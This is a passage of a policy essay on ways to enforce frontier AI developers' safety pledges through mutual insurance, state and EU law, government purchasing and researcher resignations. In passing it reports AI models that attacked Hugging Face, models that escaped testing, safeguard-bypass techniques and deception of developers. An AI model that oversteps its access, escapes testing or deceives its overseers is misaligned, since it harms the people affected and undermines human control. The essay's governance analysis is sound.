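A mutual insurer could act before a disaster. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, argue that frontier developers should jointly own one. It would enforce safety standards, have industry experts review incidents, and fund safety research that all members could use. They think courts are too slow to do this, and that most lawsuits end in settlements written by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong.

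All three work with the insurance start-up that employs Trout, and the company could gain business if their proposal succeeded. In an earlier opinion piece, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, they describe it as developing the standards, audits and risk models that insurers need to price AI risks.

The mutual would get access more easily than a rival. A developer won't show its unreleased models to a competitor, but it might show them to an insurer's inspectors who promised confidentiality, as INPO's do. If the inspectors found that the developer had skipped a test, the mutual could raise its premium or suspend its cover within weeks. The other members would have reason to insist on this because their own money would be at risk. The mutual would suit the skipped-test example better than Friedman's scheme because it could charge for the breach itself.

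Shipowners have insured one another in this way since 1855. Afroze (2026) writes in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* that a British law of 1854 made shipowners liable for new kinds of harm that ordinary insurers didn't want to cover, so they set up clubs to share the cost. Twelve of these clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. The clubs share claims above $10 million and buy insurance together for even larger ones. A club can charge a shipowner more for breaking its safety rules, or refuse to cover the ship.

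Losing this cover is serious for a tanker, as Iran found in 2012. But unless the law required cover, an AI developer expelled from the mutual could keep operating and would no longer have to pay the premium.

### Losses too big to share

Both schemes work best for disasters that the members can afford. The shipping clubs have up to $3.1 billion of joint cover for a single claim, and can call on their members for a total of about $9 billion. The American nuclear scheme has about $15 billion. Friedman gives COVID-19 as an example of a much larger disaster. By one estimate it cost the United States $16 trillion, which is more than a thousand times what the nuclear scheme could pay and more than ten times what Anthropic was worth at its share sale.

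If an AI system caused something comparable, the other developers would go bankrupt along with the one responsible, and most victims would still get nothing. Because the developers would all be judgment-proof, the threat of an even bigger bill wouldn't make any of them more careful. Losses from smaller disasters could also spread between developers. If D couldn't pay its $20 billion in the earlier example, B and C would have to pay that too, although neither had done anything wrong.

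Developers in a mutual might also suffer losses at the same time. One ship's sinking rarely causes another's, but developers use similar methods and might share a flaw. One technique for getting past safeguards could work on several companies' models in the same week. The members would then all need help at once, and none could help the others.

A cap on what each developer owes would keep them solvent, as it does for reactor owners. Even a fairly low cap could give them reason to police one another. If B, C and D each owed at most $5 billion, a one-point rise in the chance of a disaster at A would cost each of them an expected $50 million, which would pay for many inspectors. But someone else would have to cover damages above the cap. Under Price-Anderson, Congress decides whether to provide more relief. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues for using catastrophe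 bonds instead.

### Who would join, and what else they might agree on

Few developers would join a mutual voluntarily. A company with good safeguards would have to help pay for the mistakes of companies with bad ones, and the least careful companies would be the most eager to join. Anthropic, for example, would have little reason to share costs with xAI, which failed the Future of Life Institute's July assessment. Afroze would make membership compulsory for this reason, although her pools are for companies that sell or use AI in finance, healthcare and hiring, not for frontier developers as a group. Trout also thinks a mutual is unlikely to form unless governments push for it. Even a compulsory scheme might not reach Chinese developers, who could compete without paying into it.

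A group of competitors with the power to set standards might also misuse that power. Its members could keep out new rivals by writing rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. They could agree to delay an expensive safeguard that each would otherwise have adopted to win customers. Members' staff might learn about a competitor's next model while reviewing one of its accidents. Friedman thinks courts would probably accept genuine safety agreements under competition law, but he would write an exemption into the statute to be sure. Afroze also wants an exemption.

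An exemption would need limits. It could let the group set minimum safeguards, inspect members and suspend their cover, but forbid it to discuss prices, customers or release dates. A regulator could also sit in on the group's decisions. Independent inspectors would help reduce the risk that members go easy on one another because each expects to need the same favour. INPO's peers were not very lenient with Peach Bottom, but they let it keep running with the lowest grade.

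### What developers do together now

The main joint body is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes guidance on testing and safeguards and helps fund safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to misuse them, and worrying new capabilities.

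The forum is much weaker than INPO. It is not known to have any power to inspect, grade or fine its members. It could presumably stop sharing information with a company that broke a pledge, but this might make everyone less safe, because the careless company would hear about new threats later. Expulsion would embarrass a developer but have little other effect, since a developer needs no licence or insurance that depends on membership. xAI built frontier models without being one of the six members.

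Developers have shown they can inspect one another's work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. That August, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff had broken Anthropic's terms of service, which forbid using the model to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing. A developer can therefore punish a rival quickly when its own commercial interests are at stake. No developer is known to have cut off another for breaking a safety pledge, even after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

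Talks about common rules are at an early stage. *King Charles to Host AI Executives as Threat Fears Mount* (Holton, 2026) describes a meeting planned for September 2026, where executives were to consider whether they needed a shared set of principles.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further, proposing that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step when it predicts text. A lower figure means better predictions.

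Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on this measure and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at the tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could comply with the limit while its models became far more capable than the limit was meant to allow.

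A number that every developer reported would still be better than February's disputes over what OpenAI's framework required. But each company would be measuring its own models, including unreleased ones, and its rivals couldn't check the figures. The developers would also have to agree on whether each other's safeguards were adequate. Any of them could slow a competitor down by calling its safeguards inadequate, so they would need an outside body to decide.

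Neither company is known to have proposed a penalty for a developer that exceeds a limit without permission. Other developers could stop sharing safety research with it or criticise it in public, and the limits would give them clearer grounds for doing so. They could also exceed the limit themselves, which would have fewer drawbacks for them and might bring in customers.

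## Could governments act together as buyers and regulators?

Rival developers would need an outside body to decide whether one of them had broken a shared limit, and governments already have much of the necessary power. They can demand a company's records, rule that it broke a promise and fine it, and competition law doesn't treat these actions as a group boycott. Governments also buy AI for their offices and armed forces, so they can switch suppliers. Several of them used these powers against frontier developers in 2026, but the harshest penalty fell on a company that had refused to drop a limit on how its model could be used.

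### Legal penalties for breaking a pledge

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois will require the same from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets safety duties for the most capable models, and the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers.

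The state penalties below come from summaries by the law firms Davis Polk and Latham & Watkins, and the European penalty comes from *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | In force | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | No known fine |
| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general; a state office handles registration | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 | None yet |
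| Illinois SB 315 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027, with outside audits from 2028 | None yet |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines since 2 August 2026 | Formal requests for information |
| US FTC Act | FTC | Rarely a fine for a first deception; about $53,000 per violation of a later order | Long-standing | Demands to OpenAI and Anthropic |

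The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. At this autumn's pace, OpenAI takes in roughly $1 million every ten minutes, so even the maximum fines for a hundred violations in California would total less than a day's revenue. Lawmakers had wanted larger fines. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first violation that caused serious harm. New York's legislature originally approved maximums of $10 million and $30 million.

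An official finding could cost a developer more than the fine, because customers, lenders and insurers could each act on it.

The state laws also let a developer weaken its own framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's act gives a developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and a justification. Anthropic published both when it dropped its promise to pause, so it would probably have complied. The act forbids false statements about following a framework, but excuses those that are reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI could try this defence in a dispute like February's, although the defence wouldn't excuse a failure to implement a required safeguard.

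The laws may have a bigger gap in which models they cover. California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In the December reply to OpenAI, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some among the most capable in the world. A developer could therefore break a promise about a leading model that the law doesn't treat as a frontier model.

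### What California did about the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California decided the July attack by OpenAI's models did not qualify. Under the definition that California and New York share, an incident generally has to injure someone or cause a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer can also count, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed his earlier, stricter bill.

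An attack can violate a developer's framework or another law even if the developer doesn't have to report it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

Bonta may also have a contract to rely on. To get his approval for its 2025 reorganisation, OpenAI signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety of each model. The source is Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item summarising a Politico report. Other officials could ask for similar terms whenever a developer needs their permission, and such a contract would be harder for the developer to rewrite than its own framework.

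New York is still hiring people to enforce its RAISE Act. The state's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September, according to Spangler's (2026) *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The attorney general created a separate AI unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

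Both states also face opposition from Washington. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, and he has since asked Congress to override state rules on AI development. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

### Europe's larger fines

For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The European Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to fix or withdraw it (高雅, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

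Developers can show they meet the AI Act's duties by following a code of practice. The code asks them to write a safety framework, keep to it and share it with the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company can comply with the Act in other ways, so breaking the code isn't an offence in itself. But a signatory that ignored its framework would lose its easiest evidence that it had obeyed the Act.

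The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which might help it learn of a skipped test. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers began. The nuclear industry's inspectorate would send more people than that to two power stations. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

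### The FTC's inquiry

If a developer falsely tells customers that it ran a safety test, the FTC could treat this as deception. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first offence, but it can obtain an order and then seek large penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises to its users. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

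In October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic 50-page demands for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors the same day. The company had disclosed the inquiry in its prospectus and warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

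Anthropic suspects a political motive. It warned in its prospectus of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on safety, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. It is also the only company the FTC has named as a target of its demands for testimony. But OpenAI received a similar demand for documents, and the FTC told Curi that people at other companies would have to testify too. The agency also had real incidents to ask about, since OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's prospectus described models that had escaped testing, according to Almazora (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*.

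### Refusing to buy

Governments could write safety pledges into their contracts with AI developers. A developer would promise to follow its published safety framework, and the government agency could end the contract if the developer didn't. The contract would have to specify which version of the framework applied.

The US government can also bar a contractor from new federal business, usually for up to three years. One agency's decision normally applies to all the others, so a developer couldn't win back other agencies by offering them a discount. European rules let public bodies exclude a bidder for grave professional misconduct, but each body decides for itself.

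A developer would lose little money directly if the US government stopped buying from it. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and OpenAI now takes in $200 million in about a day and a half. The next month OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1, presumably hoping for larger contracts later. The developer would lose more if private companies also stopped buying from it, either by choice or because the government required its contractors to.

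American states have less freedom to punish companies in this way. Wisconsin once refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labour law three times in five years. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule down because the state was adding its own punishment to a system that Congress had designed. Congress has not yet created a comparable system for AI safety. If it creates one that overrides state laws, a state that refuses to buy from a pledge-breaker could face the same objection.

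### How the Pentagon punished Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model in the US military's classified systems. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop these limits.

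Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*, an opinion piece published two days before the deadline, describes Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. He also threatened to shut Anthropic out of defence work and give its business to Google, OpenAI or xAI.

The government had a serious case. Defence officials said they did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or rush autonomous weapons into use, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. They objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI for national security, particularly during a race with China. They also feared that Anthropic might question a use of its model at a critical moment, which Anthropic denied. An army has good reason to want reliable suppliers, and in a democracy elected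 officials normally decide how it fights.

Just Security replied that "lawful" was too vague a limit. The government can rely on secret interpretations of the law, and a developer can't check what happens to its model inside a classified system. The Pentagon could have settled the disagreement by ending the contract and buying from someone else, as any dissatisfied customer might.

Instead, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* notes that the government typically reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The label can keep military contractors from using a company's products in defence work, so it affects far more than the Pentagon's own purchases.

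Anthropic's rivals could have made this harder by refusing the Pentagon's terms together, as Just Security urged, because the Pentagon had only a few frontier models to choose from. But xAI accepted the terms the same week. On 26 February, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he shared Anthropic's two limits and that the dispute concerned the whole industry. He was also negotiating for the same classified work. OpenAI reached its agreement the next day, within hours of Anthropic's refusal and despite a letter from some of its employees.

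The Pentagon had found a replacement for Anthropic in OpenAI and had less need to compromise, however effective the technical safeguards in OpenAI's contract were. Cologne had turned down a similar offer from Bruges under threat of expulsion, but OpenAI faced no such threat.

Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in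 *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

Anthropic said that the designation could jeopardise billions of dollars in revenue, and its prospectus lists the Pentagon among its risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Yet its total revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters. Anthropic may have lost some customers because of the designation, but it evidently kept most of its customers.

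The dispute is a bad sign for anyone who hopes governments will enforce safety pledges. The Pentagon imposed a heavy sanction quickly, without waiting for other governments, but only because a company had kept a limit on the use of its model. Officials would reply that they were removing an unreliable supplier. Other developers could still reasonably conclude that it is safer not to promise anything a powerful customer might dislike.

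### Can governments act jointly?

American states already act together against AI developers. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI on 12 June on behalf of 42 states. After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states sent the company a joint demand for answers (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Later that month, Alabama's attorney general followed the letter with a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

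Joining such a coalition takes little effort from a state, because one office can do most of the work, and politicians of both parties gain by standing up to a technology company. Joint action can also lead to large penalties. In 1998, 46 states reached a settlement worth about $206 billion over 25 years with the biggest tobacco companies. States could also share the confidential safety reports that developers will send New York. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sharing them through a platform that financial regulators already have.

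Countries find this harder, as they showed in December 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people, including children. The case should have been easy because anyone could see the images and almost nobody defended them. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes governments' differing responses. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain opened an investigation, and France raided the Paris offices of X, which hosts Grok. Brazil's chief prosecutor demanded that the images stop within five days, and California sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter.

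xAI responded by blocking the images only in places where they were illegal. Just Security treats this as a failure of coordination, which is fair, although separate national actions did protect people in many countries. The EU has since banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, almost a year after the scandal began.

xAI could comply one country at a time because it could block images according to a user's location. Developers can't divide a safety test in this way. If the EU made a developer test a model for its ability to help build biological weapons, people in Brazil would benefit from the result too. A single large market might therefore be able to enforce a promise to test without help from other governments. The developer could avoid this by withholding the model from Europe, but would lose its European customers.

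Just Security also proposes a network of national AI safety institutes that would share incident data within 24 to 48 hours. Separate agreements would require each government to respond as far as its own laws allowed. Governments would learn of a breach sooner and could act at about the same time, but they would still need a reason to keep up the pressure.

### When international sanctions hold

Political scientists have studied how governments cooperate on sanctions against other countries. In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), Lisa Martin analysed 99 cases and found that governments cooperated more when an international institution was involved, and when the country leading the effort accepted significant losses itself. Accepting those losses shows the other governments that the leader is unlikely to abandon them.

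In 1982, the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline while it was still selling grain to the Soviet Union. European governments refused to cooperate, and the United States gave up that November.

Britain did better the same year, when it persuaded its partners in the European Community to ban Argentine imports during its war with Argentina over the Falkland Islands. Martin argues that the Community helped because its members could link the ban to their other bargains with Britain. Italy and Ireland dropped out after a month, but most of the others continued.

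In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000), Daniel Drezner examined the surprising finding from earlier studies that sanctions worked less well when more countries cooperated. He found that the main problem was enforcement. Governments joined a coalition and later backed out because of pressure at home or because the target offered them something. Coalitions supported by an international organisation held together better and got better results.

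Both studies concern countries punishing other countries, and governments may be more willing to involve an institution when they already agree. Still, the studies' findings about enforcement fit what the German towns learned in Bruges.

By this standard, the EU is the strongest coalition of governments that could punish a developer today. The Commission imposes one fine for all 27 members, so a developer can't avoid the fine by promising one member a data centre. Foreign governments can still pressure the whole Union. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case in September 2025, Trump threatened a trade investigation that could have led to new tariffs.

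### A coalition of democracies

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed a different coalition at a G7 summit lunch in June 2026. They wanted the United States to lead a group of countries that would set rules for AI and exclude China, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that members cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips. He had argued in an essay that month that governments should be able to block a model if independent testers found it too dangerous.

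Such a coalition could have a lot of leverage, because most frontier developers are American and its members would make up much of their market. It could bar companies in member countries from using a model until its developer had tested it as promised. But the proposal came from companies that the coalition would have to police, and they reportedly also asked for limits on a foreign competitor's access to chips. Members would need to make sure it punished broken pledges as well as protecting its own developers.

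The United States would also be an awkward leader. Days before the summit, the Trump administration cited national security in forcing Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. Allies already worried that Washington could switch off the AI they relied on, so they might hesitate to give it more control. Washington has also shown little willingness to make sacrifices over broken safety pledges. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government that has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

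In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) objects that a closed group couldn't inspect laboratories in excluded countries, and that those countries would have little reason to accept rules they hadn't helped write. A biological weapon made with a Chinese model would threaten democracies too. Ryan prefers a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects the nuclear facilities of rivals as well as friends, but concedes that verification is difficult. Talks on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after years of work.

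Ryan's objection is a strong criticism of a plan to govern all AI. It matters less for enforcing existing pledges, because the developers with the most detailed ones are mostly in the United States.

### The fear of losing ground to China

Governments are reluctant to stop their own developers while foreign ones continue. If Washington made an American company pause for six months for skipping a promised test, Chinese developers could use that time to catch up. The United States might lose a military and economic advantage without making the world any safer, especially if the Chinese models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic gave a similar reason for removing its promise to pause.

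This argument is reasonable against long pauses but much weaker against fines, because even a developer that paid the EU's maximum fine could continue its research. A government could also delay a model's public release while letting the company keep developing it. The company would lose sales but fall less far behind than it would in a complete halt.

Fear of China is also a reason to enforce some pledges, such as the promise to protect model weights. If Chinese spies stole the weights of a leading American model, China could catch up even if American research never paused. Washington would protect America's lead by punishing a developer that guarded its weights carelessly.

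The Pentagon had this rivalry in mind during its dispute with Anthropic, and still punished the company, even though Anthropic made the only frontier model in its classified systems. Governments will evidently risk some of their lead to punish a developer that defies them, but none has yet taken a comparable risk over a broken safety pledge.

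## Could researchers refuse to work for a developer?

A developer's own staff usually know about a skipped safety test before any government does, and some of them would have run it. They can punish the developer by leaving, and leaving together carries little risk under competition law. Researchers elsewhere can decline to join the developer. Well-known ones can also refuse to let it use their names to attract other staff and reassure investors.

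Senior researchers have leverage because few people have ever trained a frontier model. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few people in leadership roles had received such offers, but offers of that size still suggest that these people are hard to replace. California also does not enforce most contracts that stop staff from joining a competitor, so a researcher who leaves one developer can strengthen a rival almost immediately.

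### A joint threat to leave: OpenAI, 2023

On 20 November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, employees published a letter saying that they might leave for Microsoft imminently unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. About 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed by that morning, and more than 700 by the evening. Within two days the company agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

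The threat was believable because Microsoft had promised a job to every employee who wanted one, so the staff would have lost little by carrying it out. Many also stood to lose money if they did nothing, since a planned sale of staff shares, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was in doubt without Altman. Signing early on Monday took some courage, but everyone could see the list of names growing, and by the evening it was probably harder to refuse.

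In 2023 the staff overruled a board whose formal duty was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit; they were not punishing a broken safety pledge. Many of them may sincerely have thought that the board was the greater danger to that mission. Staff who wanted to punish a broken pledge in the same way would need another employer to promise them all jobs. A rival might gladly do so, but it may well have weakened its own pledges. Staff would also risk the value of their shares, which the staff in 2023 were protecting.

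### A joint letter: "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their employers to refuse the same demands. The organisers, who worked for neither company, checked that every signer was a current employee. About half signed anonymously, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

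The letter had just over 200 signatures on Thursday the 26th, the evening before the Pentagon's deadline (Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*). It had more than 450 on Friday, 666 on Saturday and nearly 900 by 10 March. *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) divides Saturday's total into 573 people at Google and 93 at OpenAI. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon on Friday the 27th, so about half of the signers added their names too late to influence it.

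Those 93 people were about 2% of OpenAI's workforce, compared with the more than 90% who had signed in 2023. The newsletter Humans In The Loop reported that spring that OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000, which implies it had a little over 4,000. The 573 at Google were about 0.3% of the nearly 200,000 people its parent company employed, though that comparison is harsh because most of them don't work on AI.

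According to the organisers, the Pentagon was pressing each company by suggesting that its rival would yield, a tactic that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". This explains well why a group needs shared knowledge, but it is only partly right. If OpenAI had been certain that Google would refuse, it would have had even more to gain by accepting, with less competition for the contract. OpenAI took the contract even though Altman had said he shared Anthropic's limits.

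The people who signed the letter also didn't threaten to resign, so the executives could ignore it without losing anyone. More than 30 Google and OpenAI employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, later supported Anthropic in court (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). In April more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse all classified military work. Google was by then reportedly close to a deal (ICTbusiness, *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*).

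In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and some surveillance. But Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, and Google removed those limits in February 2025.

The largest letter of 2026 put even less pressure on employers. "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison later counted 1,324. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it, so staff could hardly use it to threaten their employers, though it may have helped to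 persuade politicians.

### Leaving one at a time

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 over the company's Pentagon contract, but OpenAI kept the contract. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in early September and wrote in a post that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) reports that the post had more than 115 million views within two weeks.

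Two Anthropic team leaders who stayed in their jobs publicly backed parts of what he said. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). The heads of several developers then called for a slowdown, which drew more public attention, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*).

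Researchers can't count on this kind of attention. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned in February with a letter saying that "the world is in peril", and far fewer people noticed. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert attributes the difference to timing. The public was more willing to listen by September because it had read about the Hugging Face attack and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics.

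Anthropic had issued no corporate response by 9 September, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). The company went ahead with its share sale in November.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced in an essay on 3 October that he had quit. He called the company's culture "broken" and wrote that he and his colleagues were too busy "sprinting" to consider big changes. He concluded that stronger incentives would have to come from outside. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it was improving its safeguards and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to. Days before the essay appeared, the company had scrapped a model called Astra 6.1. It announced no changes in response to Robinson's departure.

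Kalinowski, Coxon and Robinson did not accuse their employers of breaking a particular safety pledge, but an older case at OpenAI did involve one. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything like that much. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI responded by disbanding the team. Leike's departure embarrassed the company but also made it easier to drop the promise, since there was no longer a team to claim the computing power.

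### Should safety staff leave?

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, thinks researchers should refuse. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he recalls that because he loved the work, he spent years telling himself the dangers were remote, and he asks researchers to consider whether they are doing the same. He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because the companies mainly want their next model to be easier to ship.

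Bengio grants that insiders have far more information and resources than anybody outside. He also offers them another place to work. That month, Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI. He is therefore recruiting as well as advising, though an argument for leaving would be much weaker if researchers had nowhere else to do the work.

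The fullest reply is *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Alexander would prefer a global pause, but if governments can't agree on one, he thinks the best remaining hope is for the most safety-minded companies to be ahead. If they had a six-month lead over their careless rivals, they could agree to stop just short of superintelligence and spend that time on safety research, using the most advanced models available. To do that well, they would need both the lead and very good safety teams, and they would have neither if their most careful people had resigned.

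Halberstadt (2026) argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so if a worried researcher turns down a job there, somebody equally good who doesn't care about the risk of extinction will take it.

Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue, and that people who quit loudly plainly get results. Buterin (2026) objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Alexander's plan is in practice the same as that of people who simply want America to win the race, since both involve building dangerous AI quickly because the builders believe they are the good side. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander has since accepted that the safety-minded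 companies might fail to agree on a pause.

That concession is damaging because Alexander's plan requires a developer to stop just when it would gain most by carrying on, and four leading developers have already weakened their promises to pause. Coxon changed the public conversation, as Mowshowitz says, but the attention hasn't yet forced developers to do much. In the week of Robinson's essay, AI executives met President Trump and signed another safety pledge, which TechCrunch described as hastily written and non-binding.

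The two sides also disagree about what safety staff do for a developer. Bengio suspects that their work helps it release models sooner, in which case the developer will suffer when they leave. But if they mostly hold it back, a careless developer may be glad to see them go. Each view is probably right about some jobs. Researchers like Coxon, who make models more capable, can threaten a developer more reliably, but they are less likely to know whether it skipped a safety test.

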